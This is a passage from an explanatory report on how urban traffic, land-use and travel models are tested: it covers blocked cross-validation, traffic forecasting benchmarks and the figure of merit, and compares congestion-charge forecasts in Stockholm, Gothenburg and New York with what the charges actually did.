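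As in the toll example, live counts can't test the model's rules about how people would respond to a new policy such as closing the bridge. Live correction can even make the model worse if the twin adjusts the wrong thing. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks a lane just before a camera, the camera will record fewer cars. A twin that uses this count to update the trip table may lower its estimate of how many people want to travel. It will then match the traffic on the street that morning but underestimate the traffic that the bridge closure would push elsewhere.

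## How are learned models tested on places and years they have not seen?

A city can check a traffic forecast every hour on a road that has a counter, but councils also want estimates for streets that have never had a counter, and forecasts for next year. To test a learned model for those uses, researchers withhold some of the data during training, then compare the model's predictions with it. The score depends heavily on which data they withhold.

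### Hiding records at random

In a constructed example, a model estimates a home's price per square metre by copying that of the nearest home with a known sale. The city has four districts in a row, with average prices of $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 per square metre. Each home is equally likely to be $200 above or below its district's average.

If researchers test a home-price model by hiding a tenth of the sales at random, nearly every hidden home still has a neighbour in the training data, and the model's average error is $200. If they hide a whole district, the model has to copy prices from the next district, and its average error is $1,000. The $200 is a fair estimate of the error when filling gaps between known sales, but it is far too low for a district with no sales.

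Spatial blocking keeps whole areas out of the training data, and temporal blocking keeps out continuous periods. Without temporal blocking, a model may be tested on the traffic count for 8:05 after training on the counts for 8:00 and 8:10.

Ecologists have studied this problem more than urban modellers have. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) ran simulations and case studies in which they hid data from models either at random or in blocks. They found blocking almost always more appropriate when the goal is to predict new data or to pick out causal inputs, and they recommend it even if a model's errors show no visible pattern. They suggest also blocking by the value of an input when a model has to extrapolate. For example, a city could hide its hottest weeks from a building-energy model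 to test how it might perform in a heatwave.

The choice of test can change how well a published model appears to perform. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argued in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* that some ecological maps scored well only because the tests ignored that neighbouring places resemble each other. The models predicted poorly under spatial tests.

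### When blocking is too harsh

Blocking can also mislead, by overstating the error. If 90% of the homes in the example are in areas with known sales and 10% are in areas without any, the average error over the whole city is $280. Random hiding would give $200, which is too low, and blocking by district would give $1,000, which is far too high.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) instead recommend a probability sample, in which test locations are drawn by chance from the whole area the map covers and then measured. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy however much neighbouring places resemble one another. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report that researchers agree on this ideal but disagree about what to do when no such sample exists, which is common.

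Cities usually lack a random sample of streets, because engineers don't choose the sites of permanent counters at random. A city could create one by drawing 50 streets at random from its full list and putting a temporary counter on each for two weeks. Until it does, it makes sense to hide data in a way that resembles the model's real task. Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla (2023), in *Spatial+*, tested several ways of hiding data on house prices and forest biomass. Their own method's estimates came closest to the true error where the places to predict clearly differed from the sampled ones.

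The choice matters for traffic too, since the relative error of the Paris network from the first section was about twice as high on local streets as in districts with other counters. Researchers also need to decide what counts as near. *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* (Velikonivtsev, Alimaskina and colleagues, 2025) compared delays on pairs of road segments in two large cities. The relationship between delays depended more closely on distance along the road network than on straight-line distance, and it extended over longer distances in rush hour. A test may therefore still be too easy if a researcher hides a square area of the map but trains on the road that feeds it.

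### The traffic benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare learned traffic forecasters on a few public datasets, nearly all from highway sensors in California. The usual task is to take the last 12 five-minute readings from each sensor and forecast the next 12. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists what the datasets contain, and *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of different models on them. The table combines the two. Errors are in miles per hour for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, and in vehicles per five minutes for the others.

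| Dataset | Sensors | Period | Linear model | Linear model with time of day | STID (no graph) | D²STGNN (graph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 207 | Mar–Jun 2012 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| PEMS-BAY | 325 | Jan–Jun 2017 | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| PEMS03 | 358 | Sep–Nov 2018 | 21.60 | 17.08 | 15.33 | 14.63 |
| PEMS04 | 307 | Jan–Feb 2018 | 27.79 | 22.01 | 18.35 | 18.32 |
| PEMS07 | 883 | May–Aug 2017 | 31.54 | 24.52 | 19.61 | 19.49 |
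| PEMS08 | 170 | Jul–Aug 2016 | 22.42 | 17.90 | 14.21 | 14.10 |

Researchers split datasets such as PEMS08 by time, training on the earlier part of each period and testing on the last 20%. But PEMS08 covers only 62 days, so models are tested on the final 12 days of the same summer at the same 170 sensors, not on a new season or new roads. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* corrects a leak in the data behind its long California archive. Earlier processing had filled some gaps with readings from later in the day, which can pass information about the future to the model.

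*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that models may be tuned to the two or three highway networks on which almost all of them are compared. Velikonivtsev and colleagues published data for two cities that are a better match for a city twin. The data cover every road segment, almost 100,000 in the larger city, every five minutes from July to November 2024. The counts come from vehicles with GPS, so they understate total traffic. Many existing graph networks are too slow for road networks of that size.

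### Graph networks against simple rules

In the table, the graph networks clearly beat the linear models, which use only each sensor's own history. Adding the time of day to the linear model closes much of the gap, and STID closes most of the rest. STID is a fairly simple neural network that has no road map but learns a short list of numbers for each sensor, each time of day and each day of the week. D²STGNN still beats STID on all six datasets, by 8% on METR-LA but by less than 1% on PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08. Part of that margin may come from differences between the two designs other than the road map.

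Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, tested a simple rule on ten transport datasets. It takes the historical average for the time of day and week and corrects it with a linear regression. On the PEMS04 data, its error was 20.0 vehicles, lower than the published errors of all but three of the neural networks they listed. For bicycle trips in New York, the historical average alone had an average error of 1.73 trips, compared with 1.74 for a specialised graph network.

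Published errors do not rank models reliably. A network called Graph WaveNet has an error of 24.9 on the PEMS04 benchmark in the table of Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, but 18.8 in the audit by Martin and colleagues. This difference is larger than the difference between most of the rival networks, probably because researchers tune and run other people's models with varying care. A buyer who reads that a new model beats Graph WaveNet by 20% needs to know which Graph WaveNet result it was compared with.

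Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues focused on Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon. They gave it the past week of readings and did no further training, a practice called zero-shot forecasting. Its error on PEMS04 was 18.8, about the same as the better figure for Graph WaveNet. It had the lowest errors on most of the ten datasets. Its 80% ranges usually contained about 80% of the true values, but they were too narrow for Shenzhen taxi speeds and New York bicycles.

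METR-LA was the exception. In hour-ahead forecasts on that dataset, Chronos-2 was off by 4.7 miles per hour, compared with 3.6 for a graph network and 4.2 for the historical average. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that interactions between roads are more complex in METR-LA, so an explicit road graph may help. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because graph networks normally get only the last hour of readings. Anyone can download the benchmark, so a city that buys a general model should check that its training data did not include it.

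The recent results support using a graph network on highways with dense sensors and frequent jams, but not buying one for a city before someone has compared its predictions with the historical average on that city's own streets.

### A year later

In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained learned models on one year of urban data, then tested each on late dates in that year and on the same dates in a later year. Each model's average error in both tests is shown below for three of the six datasets. The plain network is STID without the numbers it learns for each sensor.

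| Data | Plain network | STID | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich pedestrians, 2019 and 2020 | 33.4, then 36.4 | 27.9, then 38.5 | 30.0, then 48.5 |
| New York road speeds, 2019 and 2020 | 5.3, then 4.5 | 4.7, then 6.2 | 4.8, then 6.8 |
| California highway flow, 2016 and a later summer | 16.1, then 16.2 | 14.3, then 36.8 | 14.7, then 25.4 |

The plain network was the worst of the three models in the same year and the best in the later one, so the usual same-year test would have led to the wrong choice for the later year on all three datasets. This reversal doesn't always happen. On the other three datasets (bicycle trips, taxi trips and residents' complaints), STID stayed level with or ahead of the plain network.

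The 2020 tests include the pandemic, but the largest jump in error is in the California data, which predate it. The researchers think the models relied too much on what they had learned about each sensor. To support this, they randomly switched off some of those learned numbers during training, a technique called dropout. On the California data, this cut STID's later-year error from 54 to 24, by a measure that penalises large misses. The same pattern would appear if some sensors had moved or changed labels between the two summers. Yin and colleagues note that nobody has verified this over the whole California archive.

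Models of individual people can lose even more accuracy when habits change. *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (2024) trained models on data up to 11 March 2020 to predict where a person would go next, and scored them on whether the true destination was among their top five guesses. By July and August, a model based on each person's own past had lost 44% of its predictive power since the first month of the test, while one based on the movements of everyone in the city had lost less than 5%.

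Updating a model as readings arrive helps, and a simple method may be enough. *EvoST* (2026) adapts a forecaster without retraining it. On three sensor networks it reduced the error by 7%, 11% and 22%, but a simple running correction achieved most of that. Across ten networks, the full method was only 0.8% better than the running correction. Like the live corrections in the last section, this kind of updating can't forecast the shift itself.

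### New roads and other cities

Sensor networks change too. Yin and colleagues used California's records to list the sensors in nine districts each year, going as far back as 1999, and retrained models on each year's list. One method had the lowest error across all sensors in eight of the districts, but it was usually not the best on newly added sensors. A city therefore needs separate scores for new and old locations. Even the scores for new sensors don't apply to roads without any readings, because the new sensors contributed data to that year's training.

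*Traffic Forecasting on New Roads Using Spatial Contrastive Pre-Training (SCPT)* (2023) tested a model on roads left out of its training, giving it two days of traffic data from each unfamiliar road and no retraining. The paper's method consistently improved forecasts on four datasets. It would be useful in the week after a road opens, but a planner deciding whether to build the road doesn't have those two days of data, and traffic on nearby roads will also change once it opens.

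Work on transfer between cities has a similar limit. In *GAS-PFN*, Natter, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a network entirely on artificial traffic generated on pieces of real road networks, then applied it to six real sensor networks without changing its parameters. Its average squared error for forecasts 90 minutes ahead was 34% lower than that of its closest predecessor and 28% lower than the average for four general forecasting models. Every model in this test had only 90 minutes of continuous recent readings, whereas Chronos-2 had a week in the study by Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, so the result doesn't settle which model is better for a city with long, unbroken records.

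The network also received 32 past stretches of data from every sensor in the new place. Its ability to interpret a city's history quickly transfers, but the new city still has to supply that history. Reusing a trained network could save much computing, since Natter and colleagues cite a study in which training a forecaster on about a third of California's highway network took nearly eight days on one graphics processor. The result is not evidence that a model trained in Los Angeles can estimate traffic in a city without sensors, or that drivers in two cities would respond alike to a toll.

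### Land-use change and the figure of merit

Models of land-use change can easily get high scores because most land stays the same from one decade to the next. In a constructed example, 50 of a map's 1,000 cells change from fields to buildings. A model predicts 50 changes but gets only 10 right, so it misses 40 real changes and predicts 40 that don't happen.

The remaining 910 cells are correctly unchanged, so the model is right about 920 cells and its accuracy is 92%. A map that predicts no change at all is right about 950 cells and scores 95%. The figure of merit avoids this problem by ignoring the cells that everyone gets right:

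figure of merit = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The figure of merit here is 10 / (10 + 40 + 40), or 11%, while the no-change map scores zero. Picking 50 cells at random would give 2.5 hits on average and a figure of merit of about 2.6%, so the model still found four times as many changes as chance would.

*Comparing the Input, Output, and Validation Maps for Several Models* (Pontius, Boersma and colleagues, 2008) applied such measures to 13 applications of nine land-change models, some of them rule-based simulators and others fitted to data. The cases came from nine countries and seven laboratories, according to a later chapter by Pontius. Each laboratory supplied a map of the starting year, a map of a later year and the model's prediction for that later year. All three are necessary because comparing only the last two can't separate correctly predicted change from land that stayed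 the same.

Applications where more net change had happened scored higher on the figure of merit. This may be partly because random guessing also scores higher when more cells change. If 300 of 1,000 cells change and someone picks 300 at random, the expected figure of merit is 18%, compared with 2.6% if 50 change and 50 are picked. A score of 15% would therefore be well above chance in a slow-growing town but below chance in a fast-growing one. Modellers who report a figure of merit should also report the score for random guessing.

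The measure also counts a new house predicted one cell away from its true location as both a miss and a false alarm, so Pontius and colleagues compared the maps at several resolutions. An error of one cell may not matter to an engineer sizing a sewer, but it does matter to a council deciding which field to protect.

### Backcasts

Models that forecast numbers of households also need to be compared with a forecast of no change. In 2002 Paul Waddell, who led the development of UrbanSim, published a backcast of Eugene–Springfield, Oregon, from 1980 to 1994. UrbanSim is a conventional simulator, but a learned model would need the same kind of test. Much of the housing at the end of such a period already existed at the start, so the simulated and observed totals would agree fairly well even if the model put all the growth in the wrong places.

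A constructed example with five zones shows how far this can go.

| Zone | Households in 1980 | Observed in 1994 | Model's figure for 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1,100 | 500 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| C | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| D | 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| E | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,100 |

The model predicts the total growth of 1,000 households exactly. Its figures have a correlation of 0.95 with the observed 1994 figures, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match, but the 1980 figures alone have a correlation of 0.99. The model puts 600 new households in zone C, which didn't grow, and none in zone A, which grew most. The correlation between the predicted and observed changes since 1980 is −0.65.

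A planner deciding where to build a school needs the score for changes. Zone size also affects the score, since merging A with C and B with D would hide most of the model's mistakes. A backcast tests a model only under the conditions of its own period. If Eugene–Springfield had no large new rail line between 1980 and 1994, even an excellent score for those years would be weak evidence of how well UrbanSim would forecast the effects of one.

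## Have city models predicted what real policies did?

A backcast tests a city model hardest when it covers a period when the city changed something the model is meant to handle, such as the price of driving. Before a toll starts, two models can match every traffic count and still disagree about how drivers will react, like models A and B in the toll example. Once drivers have to pay, at least one model will turn out to be wrong. If the modellers published their forecasts beforehand, they also can't have tuned them to the result, and no other test of a city model has both advantages.

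Researchers rarely check city models' forecasts against what policies actually did. West, Börjesson and Engelson (2016), in *Forecasting effects of congestion charges*, attribute this partly to plans that change between the forecast and the opening, and partly to missing data from before or after. Stockholm, Gothenburg and New York, which all charge drivers to enter or cross part of the city, are among the better-documented cases. All three used conventional travel models, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well learned models predict.

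### What would have happened anyway

A comparison of traffic before and after a policy includes the effects of everything else that changed. Gothenburg introduced its congestion charge in January 2013, at about the same time as new bus lanes that left less room for cars. On a sample of streets in the centre, traffic fell by 9% during charging hours, but also by 6% during the hours without a charge. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014), in *The Gothenburg congestion charge*, used the hours without a charge to separate the charge's effect from that of the bus lanes, and estimated that the charge alone had reduced traffic on these streets by 3–5%.

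If no part of the city escapes the policy, researchers can look for the comparison in other cities. A synthetic control is a weighted average of other cities, with weights chosen so that the average follows the city of interest closely before the policy begins. Afterwards, the same average serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the policy:

estimate without the toll = w₁ × city 1 + w₂ × city 2 + …

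In a constructed example, a city introduces a toll in January. The table shows average traffic speeds in miles per hour.

| | October | November | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| City B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| ¼ of A + ¾ of B | 9 | 8.75 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| City with the toll | 9 | 8.75 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

Traffic in the city with the toll sped up by 2 mph between December and February. The weighted average speed rose by 1.25 mph without any toll, so the method's estimate of the toll's effect is the remaining 0.75 mph.

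Comparing a city that has a toll with other cities works only if their traffic would have kept changing in the same way without the toll. If the city with the toll always has worse traffic than the others before Christmas, its recovery in January will look like an effect of the toll. Similar traffic trends over many months, including a previous winter, are therefore much better evidence than similar trends over one autumn.

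### Stockholm

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers €1–2 to cross a ring around the inner city. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that officials set the charge to reduce traffic across the ring by 10–15%, and that traffic stabilised about 22% below its 2005 level within a few weeks. Officials had based the 10–15% target loosely on earlier proposals, so the gap between that target and the 22% fall does not measure a model's error.

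The forecasts came from Sampers, Sweden's national travel model. Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, compared its forecasts with what happened:

| Quantity | How well the model did |
|---|---|
| Traffic through the bottlenecks | Well enough to design the scheme |
| Public transport ridership | Well enough to design the scheme |
| Driving in the city centre | Well enough to design the scheme |
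| Traffic on roads around the city | Well enough to design the scheme |
| Time spent in queues | Missed the large reductions |

The model missed the queues because it was static, meaning it gives each road one average flow for the whole rush hour and calculates a travel time from that. In Stockholm, queues at the bottlenecks backed up through earlier junctions and delayed drivers who weren't going through the bottlenecks. Removing some cars freed those drivers too, which a static model can't represent. According to West and colleagues, the model therefore couldn't be used to calculate the scheme's benefits to society, since much of the benefit was saved time.

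Börjesson and Kristoffersson add that the model was about right for the peak but predicted too small a fall in off-peak traffic. Most drivers at those times are shopping, visiting people or running errands, and they have more ways to avoid a charge than commuters do.

Eliasson and colleagues conclude that the model was considerably better than experts' unaided judgement. They also suggest that if a model forecasts that a charge will relieve congestion in another city, the charge most likely will. One success is weak evidence for a general rule about other cities, but Gothenburg soon provided a second test with the same model.

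### Gothenburg

Gothenburg was harder to predict. In Stockholm, water blocks most ways around the ring, but many drivers in Gothenburg can choose between a fast road with a charge and a slower one without. Gothenburg also charges only once for all crossings within an hour.

Börjesson and Kristoffersson report the forecasts made before the charge, and West and colleagues later made a second set with an updated version of the model. Both sets can be compared with the outcome, but the two papers cover slightly different hours and months, so some of the observed figures are ranges.

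| Quantity | Forecast before the charge | Later run | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic across the ring, morning peak | −18% | −11% | −12% to −13% |
| Traffic across the ring, afternoon peak | −18% | −11% | −12% |
| Traffic across the ring, outside the peaks | −13% | −7% | −10% to −12% |
| Crossings that are free under the one-hour rule | 30% | Corrected afterwards | 45% |
| Time saved on selected roads | – | 14.0% | 14.6% |
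| Revenue in the first year | €93 million | – | €71 million |

The later run looks accurate for peak traffic, but it was not a forecast. West and colleagues gave the model the land use and road network of 2013 and newer curves linking traffic to travel time. They also lowered the modelled charge to the average that drivers had actually paid per crossing. The run therefore shows how well the model's rules work when its inputs are right. The politicians who approved the charge had only the earlier forecast, which overstated the fall in peak traffic by about half.

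The revenue forecast combined errors in inputs with errors in predicted behaviour. The analysts had assumed that traffic would grow by 1.2% a year from 2008 to 2013, but it fell by 0.7% a year as fuel prices rose and the economy slowed. That alone would have cut revenue from €93 million to about €85 million. The additional free crossings alone would have cut it to about €73 million, and both together to about €66 million. The charge also deterred fewer drivers than forecast, which added back roughly €2 million. This rough calculation gives about €68 million, close to the actual €71 million. Improving the model's rules could not have removed the part of the error due to fuel prices.

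Of the traffic forecasts made before the charge, the off-peak one seems the most accurate, with a predicted fall of 13% against an actual 12%. Börjesson and Kristoffersson suspected that the model exaggerated the charge's effect at all hours but underestimated how strongly off-peak travellers would respond, so that the two errors cancelled. The later run supports this explanation. After West and colleagues removed the general exaggeration, the model predicted an off-peak fall of 7% where 10% occurred, also an underestimate, as in Stockholm.

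A travel survey of about 3,000 people helps explain it. Commuters who gave up driving all switched to public transport, a change the model handles fairly well. People making other trips mostly went somewhere else or went less often. The model also predicted a smaller fall in traffic when the charge was lower, but traffic fell by about the same percentage all day. A city using this model to set a midday charge would probably set it higher than necessary.

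### Roads around the ring

The charge was bound to push some drivers onto roads around the ring. Modellers had forecast the change in the morning peak on eight of these roads:

| Road | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Söderleden | +3% | +1% |
| Bergsjövägen | +15% | +3% |
| Björlandavägen | −8% | −4% |
| Angeredsbron | +18% | +4% |
| Jordfallsbron | 0% | +24% |
| Landvettervägen | +32% | +19% |
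| Tuvevägen | +22% | +6% |
| Norrleden | +34% | +26% |

The model correctly predicted the direction of change on seven of the eight roads but overestimated the size of the change on all seven. The exception, Jordfallsbron, is a bridge next to a highway where roadworks ended just as the charge began, which explains part of the increase in traffic. On Björlandavägen, traffic fell as the model had forecast, although planners had expected it to rise.

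The model was much worse at reproducing existing traffic. In the later run, it underestimated the travel time on one main road into the city by 33% and overestimated it on another by 33%. British guidance generally allows errors of up to 15%. The model also overestimated the number of vehicles crossing the ring before the charge by 5%. It still predicted the changes in travel time and peak traffic in Gothenburg well, so a mediocre fit to existing traffic doesn't rule out a good forecast.

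### Stretching the value of time

The forecasts for Gothenburg depended heavily on the value drivers put on their time. A driver who can avoid the charge by a longer route pays if

charge < value of an hour × hours saved + cost per kilometre × kilometres saved

The modellers first took values of time from a national survey that asked drivers to choose between hypothetical trips. The values varied widely between people, and for commuters the average was €11.3 an hour but the median was only €5.0. To match traffic before the charge, the model also needed a fixed ratio between the value of time and the cost of distance, which made a kilometre cost 5 cents, barely enough to cover fuel. With these values, the model predicted that most drivers with a free alternative would take a detour. The modellers thought this unlikely, partly because of what had happened in Stockholm.

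They therefore shifted the whole distribution upwards. To decide how far, they asked 1,000 residents to choose between routes linking well-known places in the city, sometimes with a charge on one route. The new median was €10.8 an hour, and a kilometre now cost about 11 cents.

In a constructed example, the charge is €1 and the free route is 6 minutes and 5 kilometres longer. With the original values, the detour costs the median commuter 75 cents, less than the charge, but with the new ones it costs €1.62. If the values of time follow the lognormal distribution the modellers used, this change cuts the share of commuters who take the detour from about 62% to 25%.

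The forecast made before the charge exaggerated the detours even with the higher values, as the eight roads show, but it would have been much further off without those values. West and colleagues conclude that modellers shouldn't put values of time from this kind of survey directly into a model of route choice.

The correction may also have worked for the wrong reason. In the local survey, people tended to prefer large roads even when they were slower, longer and subject to a charge. If drivers like large roads for their own sake, a high value of time reproduces the effect of that preference in Gothenburg but would give misleading predictions in a city where the free route is the motorway. This is another case of equifinality, and traffic counts from Gothenburg alone can't show which explanation is right.

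### New York's $9 toll

New York started charging drivers on 5 January 2025. Most cars pay $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street during the day, though the highways along the rivers are exempt. Officials had adopted a $15 toll in March 2024, but the governor paused it before it began. In November they settled on $9 from 2025, $12 from 2028 and $15 from 2031. By then the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's transit and collects the toll, had published forecasts for many different tolls, so it is easy to compare the outcome with the wrong forecast. The MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2* (2024) contains the forecast for the toll that drivers actually pay. The outcomes below come from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026).

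| Quantity | Forecast for $9 | Observed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | −13.4% | −11% (January to October) |
| Driving in the zone | – | −7.1% (January to September) |
| Driving in the zone, on the exempt highways and on the crossings | −6.4% | −5.8% (January to September) |
| Net revenue | $0.5 billion a year | $468 million by the end of October |

On a like-for-like comparison, the forecast was slightly too optimistic about both driving and entries. It predicted a 6.4% fall in driving, and the actual fall over the same area was 5.8%. The headline fall of 7.1% is for a smaller area, which leaves out the exempt highways and the bridges and tunnels into the zone.

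These misses are all small. Officials wanted at least 10% fewer entries and 5% less driving, and the forecast was right that a $9 toll would achieve both. The remaining gaps could be errors in the model or in the measurements of what happened.

### How many vehicles stayed away?

The tolling system counts vehicles precisely, but the MTA had to estimate how many would have come without the toll. It started from counts on an October Wednesday in 2022 and another in 2023, about 640,000 vehicles each. It then adjusted for weekends and used traffic on the bridges and tunnels to adjust for the season. The resulting baseline varies by month but assumes that, without the toll, traffic would not have grown or shrunk since 2023.

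If traffic would have grown by 2% without the toll, the toll reduced entries by 12.7% rather than 11%, which is close to the forecast of 13.4%. If traffic would have shrunk by 2%, the reduction was 9.2%, short of the 10% goal. The counts also include vehicles that stayed on the exempt highways and paid no toll, because older counts didn't separate them.

### Two estimates of driving

The 7.1% figure is uncertain because no one records every mile that every vehicle drives. StreetLight Data, a transportation data company, estimated the total with two models, one based on aggregated GPS data and the other on data from internet-connected vehicles.

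| Change from 2024 to 2025 | GPS model | Connected-vehicle model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone only | −3.7% | −10.5% | −7.1% |
| Zone, exempt highways and crossings | −3.2% | −8.4% | −5.8% |

StreetLight recommended averaging the two percentages, and the MTA did. The average is close to the forecast, but neither model's estimate is. According to the GPS model, driving fell half as much as forecast and the toll missed its 5% goal. According to the connected-vehicle model, driving fell more than forecast and the toll easily met the goal. The GPS model's estimate of driving before the toll is also about 19% higher than the connected-vehicle model's.

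StreetLight's models show driving on the exempt highways falling by 2% and 6%, but traffic counts on one of those highways, the FDR Drive, give some reason for caution about both estimates. Near the Brooklyn Bridge, peak-hour counts in March and April 2025 were between 1% and 12% higher than in October 2024. These counts come from one location and compare different months, so they don't prove the models wrong. Temporary counters on a random sample of Manhattan streets, before and after the toll, would have given a better answer, but it is too late to collect the counts from before.

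### Did traffic speed up?

*The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, Stanford and Yale, uses a synthetic control to measure the toll's effect on speeds. It compares New York with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, using Google Maps data from September 2024 to February 2025. In the zone, average weekday speeds between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. rose from 8.2 to 9.7 mph, or 18%. Traffic also sped up in most of the other cities, and after allowing for this, the researchers attribute a 15% rise to the toll.

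The MTA used speeds from another provider, HERE Technologies, and found a much smaller gain. Average weekday speeds in the zone and on exempt highways rose 15%, from 8.0 mph in September to December 2024 to about 9.3 mph in January and February 2025. But the average was already 8.9 mph in January and February 2024, when there was no toll, so the gain from a year earlier was only about 4%.

The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Comparing Manhattan with the five other cities removes the usual winter speed-up only if theirs is as large as Manhattan's, and the main data begin too late to include a previous winter. Comparing the same months in two years removes seasonal effects but ignores trends. If Manhattan's traffic was getting slower each year, the toll raised speeds by more than 4%. The true effect on speeds in the first two months probably lies between the two estimates.

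Neither estimate can be used to test the MTA's travel model, because the November forecast for the $9 toll doesn't include speeds. But they show why speeds are harder to forecast than traffic. Cook and colleagues found that the number of cars fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but that speeds rose by over 5 mph more on the bridge, which had been close to the point where a few extra cars cause a jam.

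### Trucks in the Bronx

Many people in the South Bronx feared that trucks would avoid the toll by driving through their neighbourhoods, which already have heavy traffic and high rates of asthma. The MTA's earlier analysis had predicted that diversions would increase truck traffic in some disadvantaged communities. The November document has no truck forecast for the $9 toll. It says only that the effects would be within the range already studied, and it keeps the promised measures, including $20 million for asthma care.

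So there is no number to score. The MTA's evaluation concludes that the toll has had fewer adverse effects than the environmental review predicted. But that review covered tolls of up to $23, so the comparison can't separate the quality of the forecast from the effect of a lower toll.

Truck counts can still help show whether many trucks were diverted. About 23,800 trucks entered the zone and exempt highways on an average weekday in October 2025, which the MTA estimates is 500 fewer than a year earlier. If all 500 had switched to the Triborough Bridge into the South Bronx, which carries about 7,500 trucks a day, truck traffic there would have risen by nearly 7%. Instead it fell by 0.9% between January and August, according to a Streetsblog article by the traffic analyst Charles Komanoff (2025). Truck traffic on the MTA's other nine crossings rose by 2.6% in total.

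Komanoff, who has long campaigned for the toll, credits it with most of the difference. But the crossings where truck traffic rose include the Throgs Neck and Whitestone bridges, which also lead into the Bronx, so the total for the other nine may include diverted trucks. Komanoff attributes the increases to a growing economy and more home deliveries, and he may well be right.

Other evidence points to small changes. Cook and colleagues found that the toll reduced average speeds on roads in the Bronx by 2.5% in its first two months, although trips from the Bronx to the zone got faster. Komanoff and the data scientist Todd Schneider later analysed more than 30,000 Uber trips and found that speeds on neighbourhood streets in the South Bronx had fallen by only 0.5%. The MTA checked travel times on the approaches to the George Washington Bridge, including the Cross Bronx and Major Deegan expressways.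 In the hours it compared directly, average times changed by −21 to +11 seconds.

The MTA compared the last six months of 2024 with the first three of 2025, when traffic was lighter in most cities, so its check could have missed a small slowdown. Speed data also can't show whether trucks replaced cars, which matters for air pollution. The evidence is good enough to reject a large diversion into the South Bronx but not a small one. Comparing truck counts on the borough's expressways with those in similar boroughs or cities would be a better test.

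### A regional model and a spreadsheet

The MTA's forecasts come from a conventional travel model of the region. Its *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation* (2024), for the $15 toll, credits its tables to the Best Practice Model and the engineering firm WSP. The tables include traffic at individual crossings in 2023 and 2045. Officials need that detail for a legal review, because they have to say which roads and stations might get busier and what they will do about it.

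Komanoff's own model, the Balanced Transportation Analyzer, is a public spreadsheet in which anyone can change the toll and see the estimated effect on traffic and revenue. It is useful for comparing toll schemes quickly and for checking how much a result depends on an assumption, but it can't replace a regional model for predicting which bridge trucks will use.

The disagreement over the Bronx was partly about which effect would dominate. Komanoff predicted in 2022 that fewer trips into the zone would mean less traffic across the region, because most of those trips begin outside it. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of economists in which 90% expected the toll to cut congestion substantially inside the zone, but most were uncertain about the roads just outside it. Their own results mostly support Komanoff. On roads outside the zone, speeds rose by 16% where 80–100% of the cars had been heading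 for the zone, and by 4% where under 20% had been. The fall in the Bronx is an exception that a borough average could easily hide.

### Larger samples of forecasts

Three cities can't show how large a typical error is. West and colleagues summarise studies that compare many forecasts with later counts:

| Type of project | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Large rail projects | Forecasts significantly overestimated passengers |
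| Toll roads in Europe, the US and Australia | Forecasts generally overestimated traffic |
| Toll roads in some more recent studies | Forecasts were fairly accurate |
| Roads without tolls | Most studies found underestimates, one a slight overestimate |
| London's congestion charge | The forecast slightly underestimated the fall in traffic |

The errors partly follow incentives, since rail projects and toll roads look better with more users. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studied the rail forecasts, mainly blamed deliberate manipulation of the assumptions, and another researcher blamed optimism about revenue for the errors on toll roads. Years of outside scrutiny may explain the more accurate toll forecasts. The underestimates for free roads fit Duranton and Turner's results, which imply that models will predict too little traffic if they leave out the new traffic that roads attract.

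These samples measure the error of the whole forecast, including wrong guesses about the economy and fuel prices. They are less useful than the later run in Gothenburg for finding faults in a model's rules, but more useful to a council deciding on a new road. The council will also have to guess next decade's fuel price, so its forecast will probably be about as wrong as past forecasts for similar roads.

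### The same test for a learned model

Modellers could test a learned model on a toll in the same way. They would train it on data from before the toll, fix its parameters, publish its forecast and wait for the outcome. Eliasson (2019), in *Modeling Reliability Benefits*, applied a version of this design to the narrower question of how much travel times vary from day to day. He fitted several models to data from before Stockholm's charge, then compared their forecasts with data from after it.

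To predict the effect of a city's first toll, a neural network would need examples from other cities or from a simulator, and the test would show whether those examples apply to that city. A later increase in the toll is a fairer test, because the city's own data then include drivers' response to a price.

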